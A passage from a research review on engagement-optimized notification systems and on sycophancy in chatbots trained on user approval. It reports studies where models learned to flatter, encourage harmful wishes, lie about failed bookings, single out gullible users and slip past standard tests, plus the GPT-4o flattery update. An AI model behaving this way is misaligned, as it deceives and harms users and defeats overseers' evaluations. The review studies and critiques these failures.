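| Send everything | +2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.4 | 0 | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

Sending everything within the existing limit produced about 17% more notifications but only about 3% more opens. People therefore opened the additional notifications roughly a sixth as often as the usual ones. Yet the policy that sent the most notifications also had the largest gain in daily users, so a company that judged the test by that measure alone would have chosen it.

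O'Brien and colleagues preferred the version with κ = 0.2, which sent fewer notifications and still increased daily users. The other two streak models cut notifications by more than twice as much, but lost some daily users. The share of people who kept notifications on didn't change significantly under any policy. Few people change this setting in a given month, so a 33-day test could easily miss a slow rise in the number who switch notifications off.

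### Learning from LinkedIn's records

An agent that learns by trial and error on a live platform may send many unwelcome notifications before it improves. LinkedIn avoided this with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from records of past decisions and makes none of its own until training is over. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected a week of records from a small percentage of users. During that week, the old system sometimes made random choices, so the records included some decisions it wouldn't otherwise have made. The reward combined three objectives:

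reward = w₁ × visits to the site + w₂ × predicted clicks − w₃ × notifications sent

The last term is a fixed penalty for each notification. The state also includes how many notifications the user received in the past week and when they last visited, so the agent can learn how frequent notifications affect later visits. In offline tests, raising the weight on visits made the agent send more notifications.

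An agent that learns offline may greatly overestimate the value of sending ten notifications in a day if few people in the records received that many, and it gets no new responses to correct the error. Prabhakar and colleagues addressed this with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the records. They tested the agent on live users with and without this correction, and compared both versions with LinkedIn's best existing system.

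| | Notifications sent | Click rate | Visits | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | +7.72% | −7.79% | no significant change | −0.69% |
| With the correction | −1.73% | +2.26% | +0.24% | +0.18% |

LinkedIn released the corrected version to all its users. The uncorrected version sent more notifications and lost weekly users, whereas at Twitter more notifications came with more daily users. Fatigue could explain LinkedIn's loss, but so could poorly chosen notifications, because the two versions differed in more than the number they sent. Neither test isolates the long-run effect of sending people fewer notifications.

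### What platforms count as success

Both systems date from 2022. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a longer trial, covering 8.8 million people who had stopped using a delivery app. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler all work for aampe, which supplies this kind of messaging system. For 11 months, automated agents chose the content, timing and channel of messages to 90% of the people in the trial, while the other 10% got the company's usual messages. Marketing staff managed the agents' material for the first four months, then left the agents to run alone.

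In the first four months, people opened the app from a notification on 65% more days with the agents. Days with any activity rose by 2.8%, and days with a purchase or similar action by 0.3%. In the next seven months, the gains were 57%, 2.4% and 0.2%, and the last was too small to distinguish from zero.

The gains also shrank towards the end of the trial. Jeunen and colleagues see this as a reason for staff to keep refreshing the material, but accumulated fatigue could produce the same decline. They don't report how many people muted or uninstalled the app, which would help show whether stale material or fatigue caused the decline.

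The company measures success by retention, or whether people keep coming back, which can differ from what is good for the user. Someone who mutes an app and is happy to check it once a week may be better off but lowers the count of daily users, while someone who comes back every day out of a habit they dislike keeps it up. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that people don't necessarily get value from a notification they open. A longer horizon can make a system pursue retention more patiently, but it doesn't make retention a better goal. This problem is more serious when the system is rewarded for use itself.

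### When asking users has a delayed cost

A system can survey users to learn what they want, but frequent surveys are tiring too. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simulated version of HeartSteps. Each day the agent first decides whether to survey the user about their commitment to being active, and then whether to send a walking suggestion. In the model, a survey reveals the user's commitment exactly, but too many surveys or suggestions reduce the user's platform engagement, which makes later suggestions less effective.

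Gao and colleagues prove that the value of a survey has two parts:

value of asking = gain from a better decision now + effect of the survey on later rewards

The first part is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. The second part is negative if surveys wear people out. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of being committed today, and a suggestion is worth 1 to a committed user and −1 to an uncommitted one. If the agent sends a suggestion without asking, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks first, it can send the suggestion only to a committed user, which raises the expected value to 0.6. Asking therefore adds 0.4 now, so the agent should send the survey if doing so lowers later rewards by less than 0.4.

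This resembles Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule, but they give the agent a penalty for each question, whereas here the agent has to learn the penalty from how its questions affect later days. It may also have to keep asking indefinitely, because commitment varies unpredictably and last week's answer may no longer apply.

Gao and colleagues simulated 42 users based on HeartSteps participants and compared an agent that learned when to survey users with one that always surveyed them and one that never did. The table shows which agent earned the most reward.

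| Harm from surveys | Commitment affects the best decision | Commitment hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always survey | Always survey |
| Smaller | Learn when to survey | Never survey |
| Larger | Never survey | Never survey |

The paper's discussion swaps the names of the two harmful conditions, so this table follows the description of its plots. With the larger harm, the learning agent fell behind because it had to send surveys to find out that they were harmful. Its rewards later grew faster than those of the agent that never sent surveys. In a real trial, the first users would be harmed while the agent learned this.

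The agents could also infer commitment from how often people were active without a prompt. When Gao and colleagues removed this information, the agent that never surveyed users did much worse. A fitness tracker that records unprompted walks can therefore replace some surveys without taking up more of the user's attention.

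## When the reward itself favours holding the user's attention

A survey agent can often disturb its user less without losing answers. A chatbot rewarded for approval or longer conversations has less room to do this, because its task is to please the user or hold their attention. The problem is mild in notification systems tuned for retention and worse in conversational assistants, which choose every word the user reads.

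Suppose a companion chatbot earns 1 point for each minute of conversation and loses *w* points for each minute that the user later regrets. A regretted minute is worth 1 − *w* points. With *w* at 0.9, the chatbot still gains from every regretted minute. With *w* above 1, it should avoid them all, but only if the designer can identify them. If follow-up questions reveal one regretted minute in four, *w* has to be above 4. Even then, the chatbot can gain points from the kinds of conversation that people regret but rarely report.

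### How approval can turn into flattery

Most conversational assistants are trained partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies to the same message and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that this works well when people can judge success at once, as with code, but less well for advice. In their example, someone keeps asking about a love interest's ambiguous signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and may even be true. Over several weeks, though, the answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, and a rating of a single reply won't reflect that delay.

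Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model flatters users or agrees with them more than the facts justify. The worry is that people prefer agreement, training teaches models to provide it, flattered users come back, and heavy use then harms them. Experiments support the claims about preference and training. The evidence that flattered users come back is based on their stated intentions, and the evidence that months of use harm them comes mostly from press reports.

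### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns directly from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down.

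| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

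In most of these settings the model behaved well almost all the time at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Versions of Gemma 2, a larger family of models, also learned it. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that a model can find this weakness through training, but not how many real people have it.

A model may learn to give harmful replies even when only a small minority of users reward them. In another version of the therapy test, 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful agreement could win their approval. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. Harmful replies would have lost it approval from the other 98%, so it gained from them only because it could tell users apart. Each conversation came with background on the user, and the gameable users'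 descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target them when the descriptions gave no hint of gullibility.

If 2% of users are gameable, about 20 in 1,000 conversations would involve them. Even if all 20 were harmful, the model would meet an average limit of 5% harmful conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training.

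Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, a subtler behaviour that the filter missed and that received the same approval.

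A longer horizon can make a notification agent hold back, but it could lead an assistant rewarded for approval to influence the user in ways that make their approval easier to win later. This remains a conjecture. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't clearly increase.

### The GPT-4o update

The closest thing to a test with real users came about five months later, on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

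OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A useful signal such as user ratings can lead training to favour flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering reply scores 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 points lower overall. If they make up 50%, it scores 0.1 higher. The two replies score equally at 37.5%, so a small change in weight near that point can change which one training favours.

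OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The explanation doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, and the results, including ratings and usage patterns, looked good. But a test that measures approval can't reveal that a model has become too good at winning it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

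OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even when users like the model. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to refine the training itself. That post put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If even 0.1% of them were as easy to exploit as Williams and colleagues' gameable users, that would be 500,000 people.

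### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how that flattery affects them. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every writer at fault. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

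The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and on general requests for advice they endorsed users 48% more often than human advisers did. Cheng and colleagues summarize these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be the average of the three numbers, which would make it a gap in percentage points. The rates also exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's actions. For general advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 questions.

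Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing replies, compared with the critical ones, on seven-point scales.

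| | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | Imagined conflict, varying its stated author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. A warm tone made no significant difference to their judgement of the conflict, so removing compliments and friendly phrases probably wouldn't solve the problem. People trusted a reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

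These figures compare flattery with disapproval, so they don't show how either compares with a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but people tended to read them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The effects were also smaller in the live chats than in the imagined conflicts, especially the effect on willingness to repair the relationship.

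The researchers measured the "dependence" in the paper's title by asking participants, after a single session, how likely they were to consult the same source again. They didn't follow up to see whether participants returned.

### From a pleasant answer to a long conversation

The evidence on longer use is thinner. Anderson and colleagues cite press accounts of people whose late-night chats turned into days of continuous use, with little sleep or food, while the assistant kept affirming a story increasingly detached from reality. In some cases, relatives called the emergency services. These accounts show that an assistant can affirm what a person says during a crisis, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

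*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some users compared their need for the chatbot's validation to an addiction, and some suspected that closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." were meant to keep them talking. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, according to a count based on word lists. These findings show what some forum members worry about, but they can't establish how common dependence is.

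The commercial motive is clearer in theory than in its effect on any particular model. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. But a company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it would gain from subscribers who keep renewing but not necessarily from longer conversations.

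### Adding wellbeing to an engagement reward

A designer could keep platform engagement as the task reward and add a respect signal for the user's emotional state. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a video recommender along these lines, which normally picks the videos it expects to attract the most platform engagement. When a user's negative state persists for about three days, a reinforcement learning agent takes over, rewarded for both emotional recovery and engagement. In a simulation of 1,000 users over 30 days, Jain and colleagues report better emotional recovery and strong retention of engagement.

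But the recommender infers emotions from how people use the platform. It labels frequent interaction and steady viewing "happy", passive use "disappointed", and either heavy scrolling with little watching or a sharp drop in engagement "stressed". Someone who closes the app and goes for a walk would therefore look worse off than someone who stays and watches. With these labels, "emotional recovery" can largely mean a return to heavy use, so the two goals unsurprisingly seemed compatible. A respect signal can restrain an engagement reward only if it is based on something other than engagement.

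### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose changing the task reward itself. They want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that optimizes for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. The mode would be for help with relationships, difficult decisions and personal goals, while immediate preference would remain a reasonable reward for tasks such as coding.

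| Choice | Training on approval | Wellbeing mode |
|---|---|---|
| When to measure success | At the end of each reply | Days or weeks later, by clarity, regret and progress towards goals |
| Whose interests count | The current user's satisfaction | The user's wellbeing, with limits on harm to others and to shared facts, and on unequal treatment of groups |
| How the assistant behaves | It complies unless a safety rule forbids it | The user picks its role, and it can disagree if it gives a reason, but the user can overrule it |

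The possible roles are a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach who challenges them. It matters whose interests count in the conflicts Cheng and colleagues studied, where flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person. A reward based only on the user's satisfaction leaves out the interests of a friend who never gets an apology.

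Anderson and colleagues suggest three signals for training such a mode. The one that takes the least effort scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another point of view. Researchers would still have to check that these features predict better lives. The signal that takes the most effort compares whole conversations by their outcomes, such as whether the user later felt more clarity or wished they had seen the problem sooner.

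Between these, a model could predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and training could reward each reply for improving the prediction:

new reward = reward + γ × prediction after the reply − prediction before it

If a reply raises the predicted outcome from 0.4 to 0.6 and γ is close to 1, it earns about 0.2 points immediately, without a wait of several weeks. Over a whole conversation the added terms largely cancel out, so a poor prediction may slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. But the formula can't correct a badly chosen outcome. Anderson and colleagues would also set limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation, which would make the mode a constrained decision process.

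They haven't built or tested the mode, so its case depends on how well it stands up to objections.

#### Delayed and sparse outcomes

Follow-up surveys would produce few answers, and many other things affect people's wellbeing before they answer. Suppose one version of an assistant improved wellbeing by a tenth of a standard deviation more than another. A simple comparison would need about 1,570 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and training involves many such comparisons. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, and collecting their answers creates a privacy risk.

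Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already optimize for plentiful substitutes such as retention, and that this can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They propose optional follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only once they had been validated. This is a good argument for using the answers in evaluation, but it doesn't show that they would be reliable enough for training.

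Flattery may also distort reported regret. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering replies made people surer that they had been right. Someone whose assistant has convinced them that they were right to cut off a friend may report little regret a month later. A model trained to reduce reported regret could learn to justify users' bad decisions as well as prevent them, so a wellbeing mode would need some outcome measures that don't depend on the user's view of events.

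#### Paternalism

A mode that challenges users has to be based on some view of what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons for any disagreement, and be able to overrule the assistant or leave the mode. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and say that someone should audit these too.

Noshin and colleagues found forum users with trauma, mental health problems or few social contacts who sought affirmation for emotional support, and they argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Anderson and colleagues' distinction between support and endorsement partly addresses this concern, because an assistant can comfort a lonely person without agreeing that their friends are against them. It's unclear how many users in distress would accept comfort without agreement.

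Making the mode optional protects people's freedom but limits whom it reaches. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Someone who thinks their assistant already gives honest advice has little reason to switch on a mode that promises it.

#### Commercial incentives

Anderson and colleagues describe the commercial pressure towards longer use but say less about why a company would act against it. Their main remedy is for companies to publish what each mode optimizes for and how often it agrees and disagrees with users. They also hope that an assistant willing to say unwelcome things would earn trust, as good mentors do. However, people trusted the flattering chatbot more, at least after a single session. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, and suggest that regulators could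 require tests for sycophancy before release.

Other critics would leave training alone and rely on product design, which companies can change faster. Anderson and colleagues reply that design features would constantly have to counteract a model trained to please. That is plausible, but it doesn't make such features useless, and they are the measures that companies and legislators have begun to adopt.

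### Published rules, dashboards and break reminders

AI companies' published descriptions of how their models should behave now cover users' reliance on them. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can simply write code for someone who doesn't want to learn to code. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also helping them find other support in their life. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is engaging.

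OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also makes supporting that ability a default. Anthropic's text concerns which kinds of reliance a person would endorse, while OpenAI's value concerns what people remain able to do themselves.

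Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A user who asks for reassurance every night would be a difficult case, because giving it follows the user's intent, but holding back may better respect their agency.

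These documents can influence training, but they don't fully determine what a model learns. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and OpenAI considers compliance with the Spec when it designs rewards. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025, but compliance was one consideration among several, and users' approval helped to outweigh it.

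Dashboards and reminders address the user instead of the model. Claude has a dashboard called Reflect, as well as break reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to give reminders to users they know are minors, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Operators must remind these users to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening would never reach the three-hour mark, and the rule doesn't require break reminders for adults.

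A break reminder leaves the reward unchanged, so a model trained to prolong conversations would still be rewarded for drawing the user back afterwards. The reminder also interrupts the user, though Bailey and Konstan's results on timing suggest it would be less disruptive at the end of an exchange than mid-sentence.

### Protection that takes effort

Reminders are one of several kinds of design that protect users by making a product harder to use. In earlier studies reviewed in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), time limits, lockouts and similar obstacles on social media reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. Chen and Gero tested whether obstacles could also keep people from handing too much of their thinking to a chatbot.

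The 24 participants each wrote eight short texts of 50 to 80 words. They used a normal chatbot for one, no AI for another, and a different obstructive chatbot for each of the other six. After each text, they rated on a five-point scale how strongly they felt it was their own. The average rating was 2.0 with the normal chatbot, and the table shows how much each alternative raised it.

| Design | What it did | Rise in ownership |
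|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Asked questions and gave no answers | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Required at least 20 words and replied with about half as many as the user wrote | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Replied with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Made users draft their own answer first | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Showed the reply only while users held down four keys | 1.00 |
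| No AI | Left users to write the text alone | 2.71 |

Every obstructive design also increased people's workload and the time they took. A text took 3.15 minutes on average with the normal chatbot, 3.41 minutes longer with Think Multiplier, and 2.96 minutes longer with Elenchus.

All six designs also took longer on average than writing without AI. Working without AI produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall of the text, which averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.38 with the normal chatbot. For a text this short, someone who mainly wanted it to feel like their own would have done better to write it without AI. The obstacles might be more worthwhile on a task that people couldn't easily do alone, but Chen and Gero didn't test one.

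The effort helped most when participants put it into the argument. One participant said that Elenchus's questions gave them directions to think in, but with Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal they were preoccupied with the text disappearing. Others got around Think Multiplier's length requirement by padding their requests, one with repeated letters and another with the chatbot's earlier replies.

The same obstacle could help at one stage of writing and hinder at another. One participant who had already settled on an argument wanted supporting information from Elenchus but got more questions. Many participants said they would prefer a chatbot that could switch between questions and direct help, or obstacles they could turn off.

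The study measured ownership and memory in a session of about an hour, so it can't show whether such designs reduce dependence over months. Its findings do conflict with methods that protect users by limiting questions. Zhang and colleagues' user-attention cost rises with every optional question, so an agent trained to keep it low would avoid questioning users the way Elenchus did, the chatbot whose users felt the strongest ownership of their writing.
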